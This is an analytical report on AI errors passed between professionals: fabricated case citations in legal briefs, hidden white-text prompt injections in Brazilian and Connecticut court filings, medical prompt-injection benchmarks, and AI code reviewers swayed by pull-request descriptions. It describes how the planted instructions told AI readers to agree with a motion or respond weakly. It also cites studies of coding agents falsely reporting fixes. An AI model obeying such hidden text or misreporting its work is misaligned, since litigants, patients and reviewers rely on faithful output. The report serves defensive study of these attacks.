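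Neals responded with a written ban on generative AI in research and drafting. His chambers already had a spoken ban, which the intern broke. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing AI. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft and requires a Westlaw printout of each cited case with the final version. These checks should work better than a ban because they can catch a fake case whether a clerk, an intern or a party's lawyer supplied it.

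### AI tools that read filings for judges

Wingate's clerk was using Perplexity as a receiving system, because the docket it drew on includes the parties' filings. Companies also sell AI tools made for courts, such as Learned Hand, which summarizes filings and helps judges' staff prepare for a case. Neals quotes interim guidance from the federal courts' administrative office that allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI. Both judges note that their citation-checking software contains AI and that their clerks have to verify its results.

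If a court's AI had summarized the Lacey brief, it could have written that California courts do not let insurers use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith, citing *Booth v. Allstate*. Like the clinic's summary with the penicillin allergy, the summary would be faithful to its source. Wilner wanted to read *Booth* and so discovered it was fake, but a judge who is satisfied with a one-line summary has less reason to look up the case.

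The same software could also make courts safer, because a court's AI can look up every citation if it has access to a database of cases. But it helps only if it does this before writing the summary and clearly reports any citations it can't find. A filing could also contain hidden text meant to influence the AI.

The record doesn't show a court's AI repeating an invented citation from a party's brief in any of these four cases. The Georgia order comes closest, but the citation could have reached the judge without anyone in chambers using AI. These cases also can't be used to estimate how often AI legal summaries repeat errors from their source documents.

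### Three rounds of AI checking in Flycatcher

In a New York trademark dispute, the lawyer for Affable Avenue said he had put his brief through AI programs three times before filing it. Judge Failla recounts his testimony in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026). The lawyer said he had found cases through Google, run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, and used Paxton AI to check citations. He then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist.

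He gave two explanations. The first was that AI had hallucinated the cases, and the second was that the automated checks had introduced errors into his citations, which he had mistaken for corrections. Failla accepted the first but found the second not credible, largely because he couldn't describe the process coherently.

The case is therefore poor evidence about AI citation checkers. Nobody established what each program received or flagged, and the only account came from a witness whom the judge mostly didn't believe. The case doesn't show that the checkers damaged good citations, or how many errors a second model would catch.

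Later events are better documented. When Failla ordered him to explain the fake cases, he filed a response that attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 decision about fake citations. The words came from a law firm's article about that decision. He then filed a reply brief citing *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. That page belongs to a criminal appeal, and the case as he cited it does not exist. He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

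Failla concluded that he had used AI for all three filings without verifying the results. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense. She also wrote that he would have violated Rule 11 even if his whole story were true, because lawyers must read the cases they cite. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time.

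### Real cases with invented quotations

A lawyer can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists and still file false statements about those cases. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a man appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit over a longer sentence he had received for playing a leadership role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to the AI tool CoCounsel, which wrote the first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

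The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations were invented. It attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to real decisions. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made a simple mix-up of sources unlikely.

The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant, but over how to count for that particular increase, which was unrelated to Farris's appeal. The brief claimed there was no evidence that Anthony had supervised anyone, although he had conceded that he had.

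Checking a citation properly means asking several questions, and most of the fakes in these cases would pass at least one of them.

| Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | *Booth v. Allstate*, in the Lacey brief |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | The *National Steel Products* quotation, in the Lacey brief |
| Did the court decide what the brief claims? | *Washington*, in the Farris brief |
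| Was the decision about the same issue? | *Anthony*, in the Farris brief |

Ordinary software can check whether a cited case exists and whether it contains the quotation. The other questions about a citation require someone to understand the decision. A tool that checked only whether cases exist would have passed both cases that the *Farris* brief misdescribed, and the lawyer might have taken this as a sign that the brief was sound. As simple checks become common, the remaining errors will probably be more like those in *Farris*. A count of nonexistent cases could then fall while the number of misleading citations stayed the same.

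CoCounsel comes from a major legal publisher, and the court warned that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even when they trust its provider. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that retrieve sources before answering. Those rates apply to the tools' answers, not to briefs that a lawyer has reviewed, and current versions may do better.

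The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It noted that he had responded honestly and promptly. Farris, who was not at fault, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### Who has to check

The courts in *Flycatcher* and *Farris* treated checking citations as the filing lawyer's duty, whatever tools or staff the lawyer uses. Some courts are making this duty more explicit. UNC Law Library describes a recent change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording clearly covers *Booth v. Allstate*, but a lawyer in a hurry might think it doesn't require checking what each court decided.

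Other lawyers in a case are also taking on a duty to report false citations. In *Flycatcher*, Joel MacMull found them. He represented another defendant and was also trying to get the lawsuit dismissed. He emailed Affable's lawyer a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief by 5 p.m. the next day, saying that otherwise his own professional obligations would require him to tell the court. Affable's lawyer asked him to check a new draft instead. MacMull refused, and reported the errors four days after his first email. Failla later allowed him to apply for reimbursement of his fees.

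The possibility of payment gives lawyers a further reason to look for fake citations. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Medicine has no close equivalent, because a hospital does not normally face a second team of doctors whose job is to find mistakes in its notes.

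This check can catch false citations from any source. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a man challenged a change to the medication covered by TRICARE, the military's health plan. He noticed fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases in the government's brief, and the court reviewed the citations and agreed with him.

But opponents can't catch every false citation or quotation. The two sides in *Lacey* filed their briefs at the same time and had no right to reply, so State Farm's lawyers couldn't respond to the false citations before Wilner read them. In *Farris*, the judges found the invented quotations during their own review. An opponent without a lawyer may not have access to a good legal database, or may not know that a convincing citation needs checking.

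### What the number of known cases means

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used count. It had reached 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company's guide to the database. Bloomberg Government had reported 712 at the end of December 2025.

The total tripled in a little over nine months, but the daily rate stayed about the same. The increase averaged about 5.2 cases a day, and Charlotin had already been adding five or six a day in December. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or the rate may reflect how many decisions one person can find and read, since he told Bloomberg Government that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

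Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. Its definition concerns parties' filings, so it doesn't clearly cover errors made in chambers. Many entries involve people representing themselves, so no chain of lawyers carried the chatbot's output to the judge.

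*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by late October. Soon afterward, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, as quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). People who get AI answers this way may not think they are using a chatbot, so asking whether they used one might not reveal that AI was involved.

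These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated research or how many false citations go unnoticed. Suppose people had filed a million AI-assisted briefs in US courts during the period the database covers, so that the 1,492 known cases made up 0.15% of them. If courts had caught only one bad brief in 20, the true share would be about 3%. The counts can also rise even if errors don't, because lawyers check more carefully or judges write about the problem more often. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings.

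## Hidden instructions in court filings and medical documents

Lawyers who file invented cases have usually trusted a chatbot too much, but some people deliberately put text in a filing that the judge's or the opponent's AI may treat as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. The text is often white on a white background, so people can't see it but software can still read it. In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States began to penalize people for trying this.

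### Why a model may follow text it was asked to summarize

A PDF file stores the characters on a page together with their color, size and position. Most software that prepares a document for a language model extracts only the characters. *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, a guide for lawyers by Sagin, the head of a Brazilian state bar's AI committee, describes an easy way to see the result. If a lawyer copies everything in a PDF and pastes it into a plain text editor, any white text appears in black.

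Software that uses an AI model to process a document adds its own request, such as "Summarize this petition". *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026), from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, explains that a petition can contain commands meant only for the AI because the model reads the request and the document as one stream. Developers train models to carry out instructions, so a model may follow a sentence worded like an instruction wherever it appears. They also train models to give priority to the operator's request, which makes hidden commands less likely to work but doesn't rule them out.

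A model can't ignore every command in a document, because legal and medical texts are full of legitimate ones. Lawyers petition judges to order payments, and doctors write discharge notes telling patients to stop taking a drug. A model summarizing these texts should report such commands without acting on them, so it has to work out whom each one addresses. People who plant instructions exploit mistakes in that judgment.

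### Three kinds of courier

A planted instruction can affect a professional's system through three kinds of courier, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Courier | What reaches the professional's system | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants the instruction | A document with hidden text | Several in Brazil and one in Connecticut |
| Someone who doesn't know that the document contains it | A document with hidden text | One Brazilian lawyer says this happened to him |
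| Someone whose chatbot followed an instruction on a web page | Ordinary visible text | Attempts to manipulate chatbots, but no documented transfer to a court or clinic |

One lawyer says he unknowingly filed a document containing a hidden command. He represented a man accused over the attack on Brazil's government buildings on January 8, 2023. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the Supreme Court's technical staff found the command in a document the lawyer had signed and filed. He said a colleague had given him the finished document as part of a division of work. Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined him R$5,000 anyway and referred him to the bar and to prosecutors. No independent evidence supports or refutes the lawyer's account. If it is true, he made the same mistake as the lawyers in *Lacey*, who assumed a colleague's text was sound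 and filed it.

Lawyers can also pass on hidden text without knowing it whenever they forward a document written by an opponent, witness or expert, or reuse an old template. A patient could do the same with a leaflet or form downloaded from a website.

A hidden instruction is harder to detect when someone submits a document written by a chatbot that received the instruction elsewhere. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* reports that Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompt templates in "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts use a chatbot's memory to influence what it recommends in later conversations. Suppose a patient clicks such a button on a supplement seller's page, and a week later her chatbot recommends that brand in a summary for her doctor. The summary contains an ordinary sentence influenced by the seller but no hidden text or instruction, so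 a clinic that searched it for prompt injection would find nothing.

### The labor court in Parauapebas

On May 12, 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, ruled on the claim of a man who said he had worked off the books for three years. The petition from his two lawyers contained instructions in white text for AI systems to respond to it weakly and not challenge its documents.

Accounts of the discovery differ. According to the CNJ, the regional labor court reported that Galileu, an AI system that Brazilian labor courts use to process filings, detected the hidden text, raised an alert and blocked the text. The judge then checked the document himself. Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that a clerk made the text visible by changing the font color. Sagin credits the court with noticing irregularities in the document and doubts that Brazilian court systems generally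 filter out hidden text. These accounts could all be true if Galileu raised the alert and the staff then uncovered the wording. They don't establish whether anyone would have noticed the text without the software.

The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, treated the hidden text as an attack on the court. Its wording better fits an attack on the defendant's lawyer, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job, though Sagin considers both targets possible. If the lawyer had asked a chatbot to draft a response, a successful injection could have produced one that did not challenge the worker's evidence. But the defendant never responded or came to the hearing.

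Santos Junior fined the two lawyers about R$84,250, 10% of the value of the claim, and referred them to the bar. Brazilian law normally leaves punishing lawyers to the bar, but he held that this protection does not cover sabotage of the court. In passages that Sagin quotes, he ruled that the offense was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI obeyed the hidden instructions. He did not blame the worker, who lacked the technical knowledge and had no access to the drafting. The worker won part of his claim.

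This reasoning protects clients but does little for a lawyer who has unknowingly filed someone else's hidden text. Santos Junior held lawyers fully responsible for the content of petitions they sign. The rule is sensible for visible text, which a lawyer can read before signing, but for white text it effectively requires lawyers to inspect the file as well as the page.

### More cases in Brazil

Within days of the ruling, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice announced that it had found petitions with injected text among its own cases. In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba fined another lawyer a total of R$32,800, as PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026) reports.

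The Supreme Court detected its first case in September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) describes two identical hidden passages of more than 400 words in an appeal about a public-sector job. They contained arguments for the appeal and a suggested outcome. The lawyer admitted planting them and said his client had not known. He said he was distressed because the lower courts had not examined his point. Two justices voted to fine him R$3,242. One of them, Cristiano Zanin, said he doesn't use AI to analyze cases.

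Most of that hidden passage was apparently legal argument, so a filter that looks for commands could easily miss it. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text would find the passage regardless of its content.

The fines range from R$3,242 to about R$84,250, but the amounts are a poor measure of how dangerous each attempt was. No court reported that the hidden text had changed a decision, and the largest fine was a percentage of a large claim.

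### White space in a Connecticut filing

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing the New York Bariatric Group in a Connecticut court over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. In July 2026 he filed a motion for default, a request to win because the other side had not done something the rules required. The motion contained hidden instructions, in white 3-point type, telling any AI that read it to agree with him and to treat a court clerk's earlier decision against him as an error.

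Someone noticed that two of Elliott's filings had more blank space than his others. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that it was Judge Walter Spader, who was reviewing the case on paper. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* instead credits someone working for the court. Noticing unusual blank space is a weak safeguard, because text hidden in an ordinary margin leaves no odd gap.

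Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of August 6 at length. Elliott said he had been auditing the court to find out whether anyone read his filings, since some orders consisted only of the word "DENIED", and that he had then copied part of the instructions into another filing by mistake. Spader didn't believe him. Elliott had hidden more text in later filings, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob video, even after Spader warned him.

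Elliott's explanation to 404 Media doesn't account for his request that the AI agree with his own motion. He said the text could have had only two results. If the court used no AI, nobody would discover the text, and if it did, the audit would have confirmed this. But he could have tested whether software read the filing by asking for a harmless visible sign. Spader pointed out that Elliott could have addressed the court's use of AI in plain, visible words, and treated the concealment as evidence of a malicious purpose.

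The AI rules Connecticut had adopted in June 2026 require people to verify what an AI produces but don't mention text meant to manipulate someone else's AI. Spader relied on the older duty to be honest with the court. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the lawsuit continue. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) describes the incident as apparently the first confirmed attack of this kind on an American court.

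The sanction also works as a technical defense. White text disappears when someone prints a document, so a scan of the printout can't contain it. Elliott objected that light-gray text could survive printing and scanning. It could, but a clerk could in principle also see it on the paper.

### The comparison with secret communication

Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge about a case without the other side knowing. Courts generally forbid this because the opponent can't answer an argument they never hear. New York Bariatric's lawyers likewise could not have objected to an instruction they couldn't see. Spader also asked readers to imagine a party arranging for software to communicate secretly with a juror during a trial.

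The analogy to a secret letter to a judge explains why hidden text is wrong without any new rule about AI. It also explains why hidden text is wrong even when it fails, since a secret letter is improper even if the judge never opens it. But a judge who receives such a letter knows about it and can show it to the other side, while hidden text is concealed from the judge too. Spader recognized this when he described it as concealed from "the other side and, indeed, the Court, itself".

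The comparison to secretly contacting the judge fits less well when the hidden instructions target the opponent's AI, as they may have in Parauapebas. That is closer to tampering with the opponent's notes. The opponent would then file a weak response in good faith, and the harm would reach the judge through that response.

Spader did not object to AI in general, and he used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling for his decision. That ruling quotes the hidden text, so if he gave Gemini the whole document, it received the injected instruction. The right response was to translate the instruction like any other sentence, without obeying or omitting it. A tool that deleted everything resembling an injection would have removed the central evidence from the ruling.

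### Whether the hidden text could have worked

The two attempts had different targets and sanctions, but neither had any known effect on the outcome.

| | Parauapebas | Elliott |
|---|---|---|
| Likely target | The defendant's AI or the court's | Any AI used by the court or the opponent |
| Detection | Reportedly the court's AI system, with checks by staff | A person who noticed white space |
| Sanction | Fine of about R$84,250 for two lawyers | Loss of electronic filing |
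| Why it had no effect | The defendant filed no response, and the court caught the text | The court doesn't use AI to review filings |

404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When the reporters asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed one and ignored it.

This is mildly reassuring, but it involved only one document and one chatbot. Zeller's *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* reports that Spader also denied the motion on its merits, so ChatGPT may have rejected it because it was weak. A proper test would run the motion many times with and without the hidden text and compare the decisions. ChatGPT's statement that the text had no influence is also poor evidence, since a model's account of why it gave an answer can be wrong. It would also matter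 to a judge whether the AI reports such text without being asked.

As with fake citations, the known cases can't show how often hidden text works, because when it does work, the summary might look normal and give nobody a reason to inspect the file.

### Obedience and harm in medical tests

In medicine, the best evidence comes from experiments, which have to measure separately whether a model follows an injected instruction and whether it gives dangerous advice. A model might follow an instruction that harms no one, such as one to add a meaningless word to a summary. It might also give dangerous advice without following an injected instruction, because it relies on a false statement in the document or makes its own mistake.

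*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,697 medical items for measuring harm. Most are ordinary or borderline questions without an attack. The rest contain an attack instruction, either in the user's message or in a reference document, such as a fake update to a treatment guideline. Another AI model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a serious clinical harm event. The "attack success rate" therefore measures harm rather than whether the model obeyed the instruction.

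They tested 13 models that anyone can download, seven general and six medical. The table shows five of them without added defenses.

| Model | Message: moderate or worse | Message: serious | Document: moderate or worse | Document: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
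| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Poisoned documents led to moderate harm much more often than serious harm. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the broad rate of harm was 59.4%, while the rate of serious harm was 1.6%. Reporting either rate alone could mislead readers about how dangerous the documents were. According to Lee and colleagues, the moderate cases more often involved framing, citations or formatting than dangerous guidance.

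Instructions in the user's message appear far more dangerous than those in documents. This would matter for patients who paste a chatbot's text into a portal message, because a clinic's AI might treat the whole message as coming from its user. But the researchers built the message attacks from medical exam questions and the document attacks from questions about research papers, so the questions could explain part of the difference.

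The absolute rates are also uncertain. The figures work out to only 67 message attacks and 64 document attacks per model, so a single case changes a rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The AI judge gave a valid rating for only 72.8% of the answers to attacks, and the researchers counted the rest as unsafe, which could inflate the rates. Two other AI judges agreed with the main one on serious harm from documents in 75% and 78.5% of cases. The rates may also include harm that the same model would have caused without an injection.

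In the benchmark, the poisoned document has already reached the model. This overstates the risk for a system that searches a large library, because the search may not find the document. The setup is more realistic when a patient hands over a page that the clinic's AI then reads.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) measured more directly whether models gave the advice an attacker wanted. In this simulation, researchers inserted instructions into patients' messages in 108 conversations with three small models, which gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 (94.4%). In a small follow-up about a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, the attack succeeded in all five conversations with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The simulated attacker could alter the patient's messages,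 which gives more control than hiding white text in a document.

Images can carry hidden instructions too. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) tested 594 attacks on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the attacks placed barely noticeable text in medical images. All four models were vulnerable. Those models are now old, and even the flagship models in the *JAMA Network Open* follow-up date from 2025. None of these experiments shows how often the attacks would succeed against the leading models of late 2026, which may resist them much better.

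### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) advises courts to separate visible from hidden text before any model reads a document. To make this possible, courts keep each passage's font size, color, contrast, position and layer when they extract text. Software can then separate what a person would normally see from text that is tiny, transparent, covered by an image or outside the page. The AI works from the visible text. The court keeps the rest, with a record of where it was and why the software removed it, to preserve evidence of any attempt to manipulate the AI.

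A simpler method is to turn each page into an image and have software recognize the characters in it. White text on a white page is then as invisible to the AI as it is to a person. However, the software can misread a dose or a case number, and the oncology study suggests that a model reading images may notice text that people miss.

Many scanned PDFs legitimately contain an invisible copy of the words on the page so that people can search the text. A filter that flagged every invisible character would falsely flag all of these files, so filters need to check whether the hidden words match the visible ones.

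False alarms matter because attacks are probably rare. Suppose one filing in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, and a filter catches every such filing but also flags 0.5% of the others. The court would get about 50 false alarms for every real case, so it makes sense for a person to read the flagged passage before anyone accuses a lawyer.

Lawyers can make the same comparison. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises them to inspect the extracted text, metadata and text layers of their own filings as well as their opponents'. This protects lawyers who would otherwise pass on a hidden command unknowingly. If his account is true, the lawyer at Brazil's Supreme Court could have found the command by copying the text into a plain editor. The check doesn't help with a chatbot's biased recommendation, because that is fully visible.

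### Separating data from instructions

Developers can also mark a document as material to analyze and tell the model not to follow commands in it. Sagin calls such an instruction simple but effective. Explicit markers worked well in the pasting experiment by Panthi and colleagues, but that experiment didn't include remarks written to defeat them.

Lee and colleagues' results are less encouraging. One of their defenses told the model to put its system instructions above anything in the documents. The rate of serious harm from poisoned documents fell for five of the 13 models, including from 26.6% to 10.9% for MedGemma-27B. It rose for the other eight, though mostly by one or two cases. Another defense used a small model to remove instructions from documents before the main model read them. With this defense, the rate fell from 53.1% to 42.2% for Meditron-70B but rose from 64.1% to 75.0% for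 MMed-Llama-3-8B, another medical model.

A combined defense lowered Meditron-70B's rate further, to 37.5%, but raised the share of harmless medical questions the model wrongly refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. The researchers describe these defenses as diagnostic tools that aren't ready for real use. A clinic would have to test any such defense with its own model, on ordinary documents as well as attacks.

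A prompt meant to guard against hidden instructions can itself give the AI too much power. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the intelligence center of the Minas Gerais courts in Brazil, offers judges a sample prompt. It usefully tells the AI to ignore commands in the case file and report any it finds, but it also tells the AI to draft a section that condemns the responsible party and sets the maximum fine. The note advises judges never to let AI decide the merits of a case, and to ask the party about hidden text before imposing this kind of fine. If the person who filed the document didn't know about the hidden text, a judge who relied on the draft would start from the wrong conclusion.

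### Limiting what the receiving system may do

A model may still follow an injected instruction, so the safest systems limit what can happen if it does. The CNJ suggests that a tool for summarizing cases should produce only fixed fields, such as the facts, the requests, each legal argument and the points in dispute, with a page reference for each. Ordinary software can then block any summary that contains words like "I grant the request", which don't belong in a summary.

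Such a filter works well against forbidden phrases and leaked passwords, but much less well against a subtle change of emphasis, because a summary can look impartial and still be contaminated, as the CNJ warns. Page references help a reader check what the summary includes, but they don't show which arguments it omits. Requiring a field for each side's arguments makes some omissions easier to notice, because the field would be empty.

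A court could also have the AI summarize each party's documents separately. Hidden text in the worker's petition could then distort the summary of that petition, but it couldn't remove arguments from the summary of the employer's response. The AI would still need to combine the summaries later, and a distorted one could have some influence on that step.

In a clinic, the equivalent is to let the AI read a patient's page and draft a summary, but not change the allergy list, order a drug or send a message by itself. An injected instruction could then at worst show the doctor wrong information, which she can catch only if she can see where it came from. The CNJ similarly warns that review by judges can become a mere formality when they have many cases and no source references or marked suspicious passages to work from.

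## AI code reviewers and the description that comes with a change

Developers usually propose changes to shared software through a *pull request*, which contains a written description and the lines of code they want to add or remove. Other developers review it, and if they approve, the change becomes part of the project. An AI assistant may have written both the code and the description, and another AI may review them. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI took part in reviewing one in seven pull requests by late 2025.

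Suppose a developer asks an assistant to speed up a login page. The assistant mistakes a check on what users type for a duplicate, deletes it, and writes "Removes redundant validation. No security impact." The developer sees that the page loads faster and submits the code with that description to an AI reviewer. She is the courier, the assistant is the upstream model, and the reviewer is the receiving system. Unlike the court filings in the previous section, the description contains no hidden instruction, but the reviewer reads its claim that the change has no security impact along with the code.

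AI code reviewers are designed to read the text that comes with a change. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, explain that the review tool PR-Agent gives its model the title, branch name and description along with the code. CodeRabbit, another popular reviewer, also includes commit messages, the short notes that developers save with each step of a change.

### Evidence of intent

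A description is useful mainly because code doesn't show why someone wrote it. *From Code Review to Code Critique*, a paper from Meta (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a summary of a change from its intent. A summary might mention a new five-second timeout on calls to an outside service, while the intent is to keep the application from freezing when that service doesn't respond. Unless the description gives the intent, a reviewer who sees the timeout in the code has to guess the reason for it.

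Whether a change is safe depends on the code and on how the rest of the program uses it. The words "No security impact", like "Allergy: penicillin", don't show whether anyone checked. The assistant is also likely to repeat its mistake in the description. If it mistook the login check for redundant code and deleted it, it will probably call the deletion harmless.

### How often AI-written descriptions misstate the code

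Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents, AI assistants that can carry out a whole programming task. They automatically scored each description on three points: whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the change touched the kinds of files the description mentioned, and whether the wording fit the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match the code. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for OpenAI Codex, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

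The researchers compared the score with their own hand labels for 600 pull requests. The score flagged only 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real. If these rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 pull requests were not a simple random sample.

The researchers also sorted 432 partial and clear mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and in 22% it left out significant ones. In another 18.8%, the description was generic or unfinished. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80% of the others. The maintainers may have noticed the mismatches, or the code may have been unfinished too.

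The score would probably miss the login description, because it has a suitable length and mentions validation, the part of the code that changed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives a real example of this kind of error. An agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every setup command. The study started from cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how common false claims are.

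Other comparisons find that agents describe their work about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the code changes. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared descriptions with commit messages and found an average similarity of 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. But an agent that misunderstands its own change can make the same false claim in the description and the commit message, which would raise the similarity. None of these studies measured how often a description wrongly calls a change safe.

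### The same 497 files under five framings

A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused by how the same content is presented. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested for it with 247 files that contained known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. The files came from real projects. Half had more than about 700 lines, but the typical fix changed only five.

The researchers asked six models whether each file was vulnerable, using five wordings of the request. One wording was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it was secure. The strongest wordings named the type of vulnerability. This produced 14,910 requests. The table shows how often three of the models flagged a file as vulnerable under the neutral wording and under the strong assertion that the code was secure.

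| Model and framing | Vulnerable files flagged | Fixed files flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, "secure" | 3.6% | 2.0% | 1.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "secure" | 75.5% | 54.9% | 20.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, neutral | 95.7% | 88.0% | 7.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "secure" | 88.8% | 71.2% | 17.6 points |

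GPT-4o-mini's detection rate (first column) was high until the researchers told it the code was secure. The high rate is no evidence of skill, because under the neutral wording the model flagged almost every file, fixed or not.

Opus 4.5 had a milder version of the same problem. Being told that the code was secure mainly made it flag fewer files, whether or not they were vulnerable. Suppose it reviewed 100 files, five of them vulnerable, and flagged them at the rates in the table. Under the neutral wording, it would flag about 88 files, including an average of 4.8 vulnerable ones. When told that the code was secure, it would flag about 72, including 4.4 vulnerable ones. It would therefore catch 0.4 fewer vulnerable files and raise about 16 fewer false alarms.

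When the request only suggested that the code was secure, the detection rates of the two Claude models each fell by less than two percentage points, while GPT-4o-mini's fell to 74.1%.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Alexopoulos and colleagues also read the models' explanations. Under the neutral wording, only 54% of Opus 4.5's flags on vulnerable files and 42.4% of Sonnet 4.5's identified the known vulnerability, and the rest were about something else. Under the strong "secure" wording, these shares rose to 61.5% and 58.5%.

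Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus 4.5 identified the known vulnerability in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral wording and 55% under the reassuring one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were about 41% and 44%. So most of the flags these models dropped were ones they had raised for the wrong reason. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, identifying the known vulnerability in only eight of 247 files under the reassuring wording.

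Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. The researchers checked a sample of 240 flags on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to a different, real bug. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%, which would put its false-alarm rate at roughly 37% of fixed files instead of 88%. The models may have seen later repairs of these bugs in training, so they didn't necessarily find them by reading the code carefully. In most of the actual false alarms, the model had overlooked a safeguard in the code or misunderstood what the code did.

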